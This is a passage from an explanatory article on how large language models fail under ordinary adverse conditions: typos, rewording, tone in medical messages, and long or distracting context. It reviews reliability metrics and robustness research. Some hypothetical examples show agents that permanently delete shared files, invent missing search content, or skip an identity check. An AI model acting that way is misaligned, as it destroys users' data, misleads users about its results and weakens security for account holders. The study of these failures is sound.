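# How large language models fail under unusual or difficult conditions, and why their reliability matters apart from attacks

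## What does it mean for a language model to be fragile?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes its answers one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions and write software, and increasingly as agents that can operate tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, to carry out a task over many steps.

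A model is fragile when a small or irrelevant change in its conditions makes it perform much worse or give a different answer. The change may be a typo, a few pages of unrelated text before the question, or a search tool that times out. A good score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks used to compare models, does not rule out fragility, because developers typically give the model each task once, in clean wording and with every tool working.

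### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one a number. UVA Research Computing's *Terminology* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 words. The network uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds.

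The context is all the text the network receives in a given round: the developer's standing instructions, any documents, earlier messages and the answer so far. This can make the model fragile, because any token in the context can shift the probabilities and the procedure doesn't mark which tokens are relevant. The network can only learn to tell which are relevant in training, and it may learn this badly. The model's output also becomes part of the context, so an early mistake is included in the input for everything that follows.

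Language models usually choose the next token partly by chance, a process called sampling. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Plain sampling picks the first about six times in ten. A setting called temperature changes these odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Even then, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, because rounding differences on busy servers can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Some newer models no longer offer the temperature setting. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests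 on to many companies' models, lists it as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7.

Many current models also write intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens per problem. They take up room in the context even though the developer never sees them. An effort setting controls how much of this text the model produces. OpenAI's levels run from none to xhigh, and Claude's run from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, users of Claude Fable 5.2 can turn the effort down but cannot switch the reasoning off. A test result at one effort setting may therefore not hold for the same model at a lower one.

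### Capability and reliability

A model's capability is what it can do, usually measured by average accuracy on a benchmark, while its reliability is how far anyone can depend on its behaviour. Engineers define reliability strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want to hold AI to that definition. They consider a claim of reliability meaningful only once somebody has defined what counts as a failure, specified the operating conditions and collected evidence for that exact configuration.

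Rabanser and colleagues accept the definition but doubt that anyone can apply it to agents yet. Nobody can list in advance all the web pages and requests an agent will meet, and it is unclear whether a correct result reached by an unsafe route is a success or a failure. They measure behaviour now and leave formal guarantees for later. This seems reasonable, as long as readers remember that a reliability score describes the tasks, settings and disturbances that were tested, and that extending it to other conditions is a guess.

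To decide what to measure, they surveyed safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and found four recurring concerns.

Consistency means getting the same result each time the same task runs. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. An airline's refund agent is inconsistent if it approves the same customer's request under the same policy on three attempts out of five, whatever its average accuracy. Costs can be inconsistent too. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

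A language model is fragile when its performance drops because conditions changed in ways that should not matter. The ability to keep performing through such changes is called robustness, and it is one part of reliability. Aviation sensors, for example, have to pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. For an agent, the equivalent might be a customer who writes "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning", or a database that starts returning dates in a new format.

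Predictability is how well anyone can tell in advance when a system is likely to fail. Nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of ways a reactor can go wrong. For a language model, the most convenient signal is its own stated confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model's answers are correct.

The last concern is how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, so the researchers multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They call this part "safety", in a narrow sense, and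 keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

### Two models that both score 90%

Two models can both score 90% on the same benchmark but fail in different ways. A patchy model always solves the same nine tenths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its success rate p on each task is either 1 or 0. An erratic model has a 10% chance of failing any task on each run, so p = 0.9 for every task.

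| Measure, averaged over tasks | Patchy model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run (pass@1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Pass@k, a measure from research on writing software, is the chance of at least one success in k independent runs of a task, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k runs succeed is p^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced that measure under the name pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that an evaluator has to compute either measure for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 90% to the fifth power instead gives 0.59 for both models, which is badly wrong for the patchy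 one.

In practice, evaluators don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds c times in n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in five runs and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs qualify, so the estimate is 0.30. Squaring the observed rate of 0.6 gives 0.36 instead, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates pass^k on average.

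Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the model's chance of passing a task. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that a model always passes or always fails scores 1, and one it passes half the time scores 0. The erratic model scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task.

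A model that fails every task every time has perfect outcome consistency, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it. Consistency also depends partly on accuracy. If the erratic model improved to 99% on every task, its consistency would rise to 0.96 even though its failures were as random as before. Small samples also inflate the figure. With five runs per task, the erratic model would score about 0.71 on average, because a few runs can easily agree by chance.

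Someone who processes the same kinds of invoice every week can test the patchy model, find the tenth that it gets wrong, send those to a colleague and let the rest run unattended. This works only if the user can recognise the bad tenth. If the failures follow no visible pattern, the user learns which of the tested invoices fail but little about next week's. The erratic model's failures can't be sorted this way, since an invoice that it processes correctly on Monday may fail on Tuesday. After twenty rounds, it would have processed only about 12% of the invoices correctly every time. But the erratic model is the better choice when there is a quick and reliable way to check the output, as there often is for software, which programmers can test automatically. The user can retry the erratic model until the check passes, while the patchy model would keep failing on the same tenth.

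Real models fall between these extremes, and two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they solve the same tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results from eight runs of each task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeed 29% of the time on a single run. GLM-5.2 passes 16% of the tasks in all eight runs, so more than half of its successes come from tasks it solves every time. Kimi K3 passes 0% in all eight. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best single-run score, 69%. It passes 87% of the tasks at least once in eight runs, but only 44% in all eight. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, call this kind of difference a discovery-reliability gap.

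A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence of reliability on its own. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows formally that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success.

One objection to this research is that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right is also always consistent. But when a model is sometimes wrong, its accuracy and consistency can differ, as with the patchy and erratic models. A better objection is that people do not always want consistency. Someone using a model to brainstorm would not want the same ten ideas every time, and the researchers agree that users should weigh the four parts according to the job.

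### Gradual and sudden failure

A model whose results vary under the same conditions is, strictly speaking, inconsistent rather than fragile. Finding fragility requires changing the conditions and observing the effect. Engineers hope to see graceful degradation, where performance falls slowly as conditions get worse and the system keeps doing what it still can. A brittle system works normally up to some limit and then fails suddenly.

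Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a research assistant whose search service returns an error. A robust agent tries again, switches to another search engine and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle one may treat the error as proof that there is nothing on the subject, or invent the missing content.

One robustness score is accuracy under disturbance divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. A model that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, and one that drops to 45% scores 0.5. A single ratio doesn't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the disturbance grows. For example, one model might get 88%, 84% and 78% as the amount of irrelevant text in its context grows from slight to moderate to heavy, while another gets 90%, 90% and 30%. Anyone who tested only slight and moderate amounts would choose the second model and miss its sharp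 drop under heavy amounts.

Stopping abruptly can be the better outcome, because collapse is dangerous when the output still looks like a normal answer. Many safety systems switch to a restricted mode once uncertainty passes a threshold, and Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a model that lacks support for a conclusion declines to answer or hands the case to a person.

### Attacks and ordinary difficulty

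Much of the public discussion of AI failures concerns attacks, in which someone deliberately searches for the worst possible input to make a model misbehave. Adverse conditions are difficulties that come up by chance in ordinary use, such as typos, clutter, missing information, unfamiliar tasks, and faulty tools.

Rare failures matter with or without an attacker. Suppose one wording in 10,000 leads a refund agent to pay out the wrong amount. A customer who writes in once has a 0.01% chance of triggering the error. An attacker who finds that wording can use it repeatedly, so the low average failure rate does not protect against attacks. Even without an attacker, a service that handles a million requests a day would make about a hundred wrong payments daily. A defence against known attacks might not prevent any of them.

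Researchers therefore test separately for failures under ordinary variation and failures under deliberate attack. Rabanser and colleagues measure only the effects of natural variation and incidental faults. Pan and colleagues include both kinds of test in their plan. They use paraphrases, formatting changes and timeouts to represent ordinary variation, and adversarial tests to represent deliberate attempts to defeat a system's controls.

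The underlying weakness can be the same in both cases. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, and the agent changes the booking correctly without causing harm. But someone who had guessed the reference could get into a stranger's account the same way. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would mark the original call as a success, so the researchers score whether an agent followed its rules separately from whether any harm resulted.

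## How much do wording, typos and dialect change the answer?

A reader will hardly notice the typo in "I need to chagne my flight", but it changes what a language model receives. A typical vocabulary has a token for "change" but none for "chagne", so the software splits the misspelled word into fragments, perhaps "ch", "ag" and "ne". An extra space can have a similar effect, because many vocabularies have one token for a word with a space in front of it and another for the word alone. The model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token, and the numbers for the fragments have no built-in connection to those for "change", so the model has to work out the word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

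It does this in a series of layers, each of which revises the numbers from the one before. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far a disturbance travels through these layers. They gave programming problems to OLMo-2-7B, an open model, at different stages of its training. They added typos to one version of the problems, and in another kept the text the same but split it into unusual tokens, such as "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". They compared the numbers for the last token of each disturbed prompt with those for the undisturbed version.

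During training, the average difference shrank in every reported layer except the last, where it grew. The last layer only rescales the output of the one before it, so some of that growth may be a change of scale. But the differences never disappeared, and they affected the results. With unusual splits, the finished model solved some problems it otherwise missed and did worse on some easy ones.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared typos with other changes to the input of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When they replaced 5% of the characters in a passage with ones from neighbouring keys, the text GPT-2 went on to write scored 0.51 for difference from the original, on a scale where 0 means identical. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms gave a score of 0.13. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since changing 5% of characters damages more than a fifth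 of five-letter words. Typos also changed the numbers inside the network more than most other changes did, but a typo can alter the number of tokens, so the researchers were partly comparing positions that no longer matched. The results are weak evidence about the mechanism in current models, which are far larger.

### Brittlebench

In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes in capital letters, spacing and separators could noticeably affect a model's accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that larger models would outgrow this problem, using eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests of subjects such as science, logic and general knowledge. The other two test writing short programs and solving school maths problems.

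The researchers altered the questions in ways that should leave the right answer the same:

- Word-level noise: typos, missing words such as "the" and "of", stray spaces, and merged or split words.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text: a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. (Long irrelevant passages are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)
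- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

GPT-5 checked whether the questions still made sense in 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes. It found five examples that had lost information needed for the answer, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 94% of the time.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the models lost to the most harmful change of each type, on average over the multiple-choice benchmarks.

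| Model | Accuracy on clean text (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

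Word-level noise lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, and model size made little difference. These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would lose, because each is the worst result in its group and the typo setting damages about half the words in a question. The averages are also uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss of 9.3 points runs from 4.1 to 17.2. But severe typing errors don't explain all of the loss. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and 6.5 to random runs of up to ten spaces, which a person could read without difficulty.

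The largest drop in the table, 21.6 points, comes from putting quotation marks around the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also included worked examples, the same change lowered the model's score from 33% to 11%, well below chance. This suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form, which is a real failure but weak evidence of what the model knows.

Word-level noise also cut Qwen3-32B's score on the programming benchmark from 37% to 1%, because the model copied the question's broken spacing into its program. It wrote "numbe r" instead of "number", so the program would not run.

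GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning, but reasoning did little for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test with three kinds of word-level noise, the model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning first, but noise still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

More noise generally lowered accuracy further, and the decline was fairly steady as the researchers added typos. When they applied two kinds of change to the same question, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one benchmark fell by as much as 45%, and the result depended on which change came first.

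### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A wrong answer can mean that the question is too hard for the model or that this particular version threw it off. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues put every version of each question to the model and record which answers are correct. Let q be the share of versions of one question that the model gets right. The variance of the results for that question is q(1 − q), the same formula as for repeated runs of a task. The variance over all questions and versions then splits exactly into two parts:

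total variance = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q)

The first part reflects difficulty, because it is large when the model gets some questions right much more often than others. The second reflects brittleness, because it is large when the model gets one version of a question right and another version wrong. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right, which gives a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it answers 80% of the questions correctly in every version and the rest in none, its brittleness is 0. If it answers half of the questions correctly in every version and each of the other half in 60% of versions, its accuracy is still 80%, but the average of q(1 − q) is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, so its brittleness is 0.12/0.16, or 75%.

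Most of the open models scored roughly 50%, and the two commercial ones scored above 25%. The researchers ran each version only once, so random variation between runs also counts as brittleness, and the true figures may be lower. Like outcome consistency, the score means little without the model's accuracy, since even a model that is right 99% of the time could score high. Harsher alterations would raise every model's score, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing models on the same set of alterations.

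Noise hurts some models more than others, so it can change their ranking. A single alteration changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, which is 1 if nothing moves and 0.94 if two neighbours swap places, averaged 0.82 after typos and 0.63 after extra line breaks. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model will do better on untidy text.

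Paraphrases lowered scores much less. Most models lost less than 1 point, although GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7. Models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o may have paraphrased the questions into standard prose that models handle easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence about how models would handle the many ways real people phrase the same question.

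### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they changed individual words. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge that Brittlebench also uses; SQuAD, in which the model must find an answer in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make two versions of each benchmark, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

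Replacing words with synonyms lowered the models' MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.6. The difference was smaller on SQuAD, where synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and rearranged sentences by 2.7. On AMEGA, which has a maximum score of 50, the drops were 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

This seems to conflict with Brittlebench. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, but only 0.8 points with Brittlebench's word-substitution paraphrases, averaged over six benchmarks that include MMLU. The quality of the rewriting probably explains much of the difference. In one MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". These changes might confuse a psychology student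 too. The researchers had instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so, and some of the 7.7 points therefore reflect damage to the questions.

Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result is partly an artefact, because the smallest models scored too low to fall much further. Llama 3.2 1B scored 26% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and dropped by 0.9 points. Together with Brittlebench, these results give no good reason to expect size alone to make a model robust to noisy or reworded text.

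### Messages from patients

Exam questions with artificial typos differ from the messages people actually write. Models often handle informal language well, which *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) attributes to training text that includes forums and health sites where people describe symptoms in everyday words. But this familiarity could also mislead a model. If a message mentions that the patient is anxious, for example, the model may lean towards a psychological explanation.

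In the MIT study *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a message changes the medical advice from language models. They used 61 computer-generated cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. They made nine altered versions of each. Some swapped or removed the patient's gender, some made the patient sound uncertain or dramatic, and the rest added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model replied to the messages. The researchers used a model to record whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or other medical resource.

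A model's advice can change even when the same message is repeated, so the researchers subtracted the rate of change they saw when repeating the original message. On whether to manage at home, the alteredversions changed the advice 7.3 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 7.0 points for typos and 12.9 for dramatic language. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a rise of 7 to 9% in advice to manage at home, but the paper's figure counts changes both toward and away from that advice.

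More worryingly, the rate at which models wrongly told someone who needed care to manage at home rose by 4.1 points on average and by 5.9 with dramatic language. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because errors in the other direction became rarer, so an evaluator looking only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The effect also differed by gender. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

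In a separate test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 written cases. Here accuracy did fall, by about 7 points, and typos lowered it roughly as much as changes of gender did.

Gourabathina and colleagues also used typos and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English, but the imitation is crude. Random errors don't reproduce the unusual word choices and grammar of real second-language English, or the consistent rules of a dialect. The paper cites research showing that models associate African American English with racial stereotypes. That is a reason to worry about how models treat people who write in dialect, but it doesn't show how often models give them wrong factual or medical answers.

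Languages with little text available for training have a further disadvantage because a vocabulary built mainly from English has few whole-word tokens for them, so the same sentence is split into more, smaller pieces. Brittlebench and the synonym study use English benchmarks, so their figures may not hold for other languages. A later section covers audits of public chatbots that compare languages directly.

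### When wording should matter

A model should be somewhat sensitive to wording, because wording carries information. "My arms really hurt" describes more pain than "my arms hurt". A patient's sex can change the odds of an illness that both men and women get, such as heart disease. A model that changes its advice when these details change has not necessarily made a mistake.

One way to test this objection is to see whether the same changes affect doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that doctors' treatment recommendations stayed mostly the same when researchers altered the patient's gender or the style of the case description, while models' recommendations shifted.

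Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with ten physicians and five models. They used four kinds of change: swapping gender, removing it, making the patient sound more emphatic, and making the patient sound less certain. Some edits were tiny, such as changing "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". No physician saw two versions of the same case, and the researchers treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer.

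On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Emphatic language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. As a group, the models were more sensitive than the physicians to changes in gender and tone. MedGemma-27B's accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%.

The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the change. Averaged over the four changes, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy barely moved, but choosing the cases this way almost guarantees that, so it isn't further evidence that physicians are steadier. The models' losses are more informative, because their advice changed where most doctors saw no reason to change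 it. Still, the researchers acknowledge that two messages can lead to the same yes-or-no advice without being medically equivalent.

The two MIT studies found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, altered messages led models to recommend too little care. In the 2026 study, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered messages made this worse. The studies used different models and methods. In the later one, the models answered yes or no directly, without a second model to interpret their replies. According to the 2025 study, a given change might not always push advice the same way. This inconsistency makes the problem harder to fix, since a developer can't correct it just by making a model more or less cautious.

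The objection seriously weakens the synonym results, because the rewriting sometimes replaced the term a question was testing. It explains some of the response to tone and gender, but probably not all of it, given the comparison with physicians. It hardly applies to stray spaces or quotation marks, which carry no information about the answer.

### Correcting the average shift

Developers can try to make a model more robust by fine-tuning it, or training it further after its main training. One approach trains it to give similar outputs for clean and disturbed versions of the same prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, point out that two summaries can look almost identical even though a number or a medical condition has changed. Their method compares the outputs piece by piece and penalises the pieces whose meaning has changed most. In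 summarisation tests, it made models more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that takes less compute. Suppose a model answers yes whenever an internal score is above zero, and a clean message scores +1. Random typos make the score vary around an average of −0.5, so the model usually answers no. The average shift is the mean of M(x + δ) − M(x), where M(x) is the score for the clean message and M(x + δ) is the score after a random disturbance δ. Here the shift is −1.5, so subtracting it adds 1.5 to the score and brings the average back to +1.

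The simplest correction subtracts the same constant from every score. This fails if typos push the scores of "yes" cases down and those of "no" cases up, because a constant that helps one group harms the other. It also fails if the average shift is close to zero and the errors come from the spread around it. A score that jumps between −2 and +4 averages +1 but still gives some wrong answers. Occasionally a disturbance moves scores further onto the correct side, and removing that shift would lose the benefit. The researchers often found no constant that improved both accuracy and stability.

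A more flexible version estimates the shift separately for each input from the network's internal numbers. Fitting it requires pairs of clean and disturbed prompts, but not the correct answers. The researchers tested it on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using classification tasks where disturbances had lowered accuracy. After changes in formatting, it recovered an average of 93% of the lost accuracy for Qwen, 68% for Olmo and 20% for Llama. The results for Llama varied so widely that the correction must have lowered accuracy on some tasks.

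The correction also made the models less accurate on clean prompts. Typos and similar changes to the text had lowered Llama's accuracy by about 21%. The correction recovered two thirds of this, or about 14%, but lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 16%. On those rough averages, it would be worth using for Llama only if more than half of all prompts contained such errors. Qwen's accuracy on clean prompts fell by only about 1%. Developers can adjust a penalty to balance accuracy on clean prompts against accuracy on disturbed ones.

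Most of these tests used tasks where the first token determines the answer. For longer answers, Zhou and colleagues have only preliminary results, which depend heavily on which layer of the network they correct. Text changes had cut Qwen's score on school maths problems by 34 points. Correcting layer 8 recovered 69% of that loss, while correcting layer 32 made the loss about 80% larger. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed service would have to rely on its developer to apply it.

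## What happens when the input is long or padded with irrelevant text?

Language models often receive much more text than they need to answer a question. A tenant might paste in a 60-page lease to ask about one clause, and an AI agent may read dozens of web pages to find a single date. Many models now have a context window, the maximum amount of text they can process at once, of hundreds of thousands of tokens. But text that fits in the window can still make the model's answers worse.

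Long or padded input can cause errors in three ways. The model may fail to find the relevant passage, a similar passage may distract it, or the length itself may lower its accuracy, even if the extra text is blank. The fix depends on the cause. If the problem is distraction, deleting the misleading passages should be enough, but if it is length, almost any cut would help.

Early research tested whether models could find the relevant passage in a long input. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used evidence best when it was near the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Tests that hide one fact in a long, unrelated text became a popular way to measure how well models find information. More recent experiments usually control for the position of the evidence and examine how distracting text and input length affect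 performance.

### How similar passages compete

Language models use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier in the text. The network gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. In a simplified version with one score per passage, the share for the passage with the answer is

e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^(score) over all other passages)

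where s is that passage's own score. Suppose it scores 9, and there are 100 unrelated passages that each score 1. The right passage then gets 97% of the attention. If ten of the others are on the same topic and score 8, its share drops to 21%. If all 100 score 8, it drops to 3%. The first ten similar passages do most of the damage.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found a similar pattern in models' accuracy. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with short passages, only one of which contained the answer. Some of the others were distractors, Wikipedia passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. The rest were random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. In one test with 128,000-token inputs, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss of accuracy, rather than the 10% expected if every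 distractor did equal harm.

The researchers also measured attention scores inside Llama 3.1 8B, in the parts of the network that respond most to the passage with the answer. On average, a token from a distractor received about 340 times as much attention as one from the repeated sentences. At that ratio, distractors that make up 10% of the surrounding text receive about 97% of the attention given to that text.

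*The First Drop of Ink* varied the mix of passages at a fixed length, but some of its filler was very artificial. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) used only natural passages. It kept the number of passages fixed and their total length nearly constant, but replaced the strongest distractors with passages less similar to the question. The model then got some of the answers it had missed, so the similar passages had hurt its accuracy beyond the effect of their length.

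Irrelevant text may reduce accuracy more when a question requires several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) added irrelevant text until the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57% on questions about a single passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that combine several. But they kept only a short excerpt around the answer, which may have left out other facts that the harder questions needed, so the larger drop is weak evidence about reasoning over several facts.

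The largest losses come from text that contradicts the evidence. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asked for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, the very small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler instead gave codes for rivers and other things, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

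This distraction was unusual, though, because at 32,000 tokens the input contained about 50 other codes for the same river and nothing to show which was correct. Even a careful person couldn't have answered reliably. In shorter inputs, where Liu could separate the effect of contradiction from that of similarity, accuracy was at least 97% when the other sentences gave no rival code for the river, and between 25 and 52% when at least one did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about contradictory documents, such as two versions of a price list, than about documents that are only similar.

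Liu also measured how much attention five small models gave to the correct sentence. That attention accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in the drop in their probability of giving the right code, compared with 2 to 8% for length. These are correlations, because Liu didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers changed.

### Is length harmful on its own?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out the other two explanations. They took short problems and put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. To check whether the model could still find the evidence, they asked it to recite the problem word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions perfectly, about as many as without the extra text, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%.

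The model recited the text and solved the problem in separate runs, so the test shows that it could find the evidence, but not that it used all of it to solve the problem.

Next, the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the evidence and the question just as far apart. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 50 percentage points, depending on the task. Larger commercial models were more robust in the test with spaces. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0's maths score rose by 6 points.

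Liu's results cast doubt on masking as a test of length. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the secret code 96 to 99% of the time when the filler was visible, but only 48 to 54% of the time when it was masked. Masking leaves a large gap in the position numbers the network uses to locate each token, and models don't encounter such gaps in training. This gap may therefore account for some of the loss that Du and colleagues measured.

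Padding the input with spaces can also hurt performance. The same small model scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with neutral text that brought the input to about 4,000 tokens, 53.9% when that text was masked, and 36.0% when spaces replaced it. But long runs of spaces are rare in ordinary documents, so they may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to length.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues provides better evidence that length matters. They began with inputs of 131,000 tokens and shortened them by removing either only distractors or only random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy by about the same amount. Competition from similar passages doesn't easily explain this, since the second method left every distractor in place. A large volume of unrelated text seems to have lowered accuracy by itself in the two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

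Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, used texts at their natural length, without padding. They report that Qwen2.5-7B's reading score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.56 to 0.30 as the texts grew from 40% to 50% of the context window. But longer stories may also have harder questions, and the test covered only one older model. Together, these studies make it likely that length alone can hurt small models, but they provide little evidence about today's largest ones.

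### Individual answers change while the average holds steady

All of these studies measure average accuracy, which can stay the same even when many answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked at each question separately. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, left out any that were real English words in common use, and joined them into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. They then put these passages before questions from four benchmarks:

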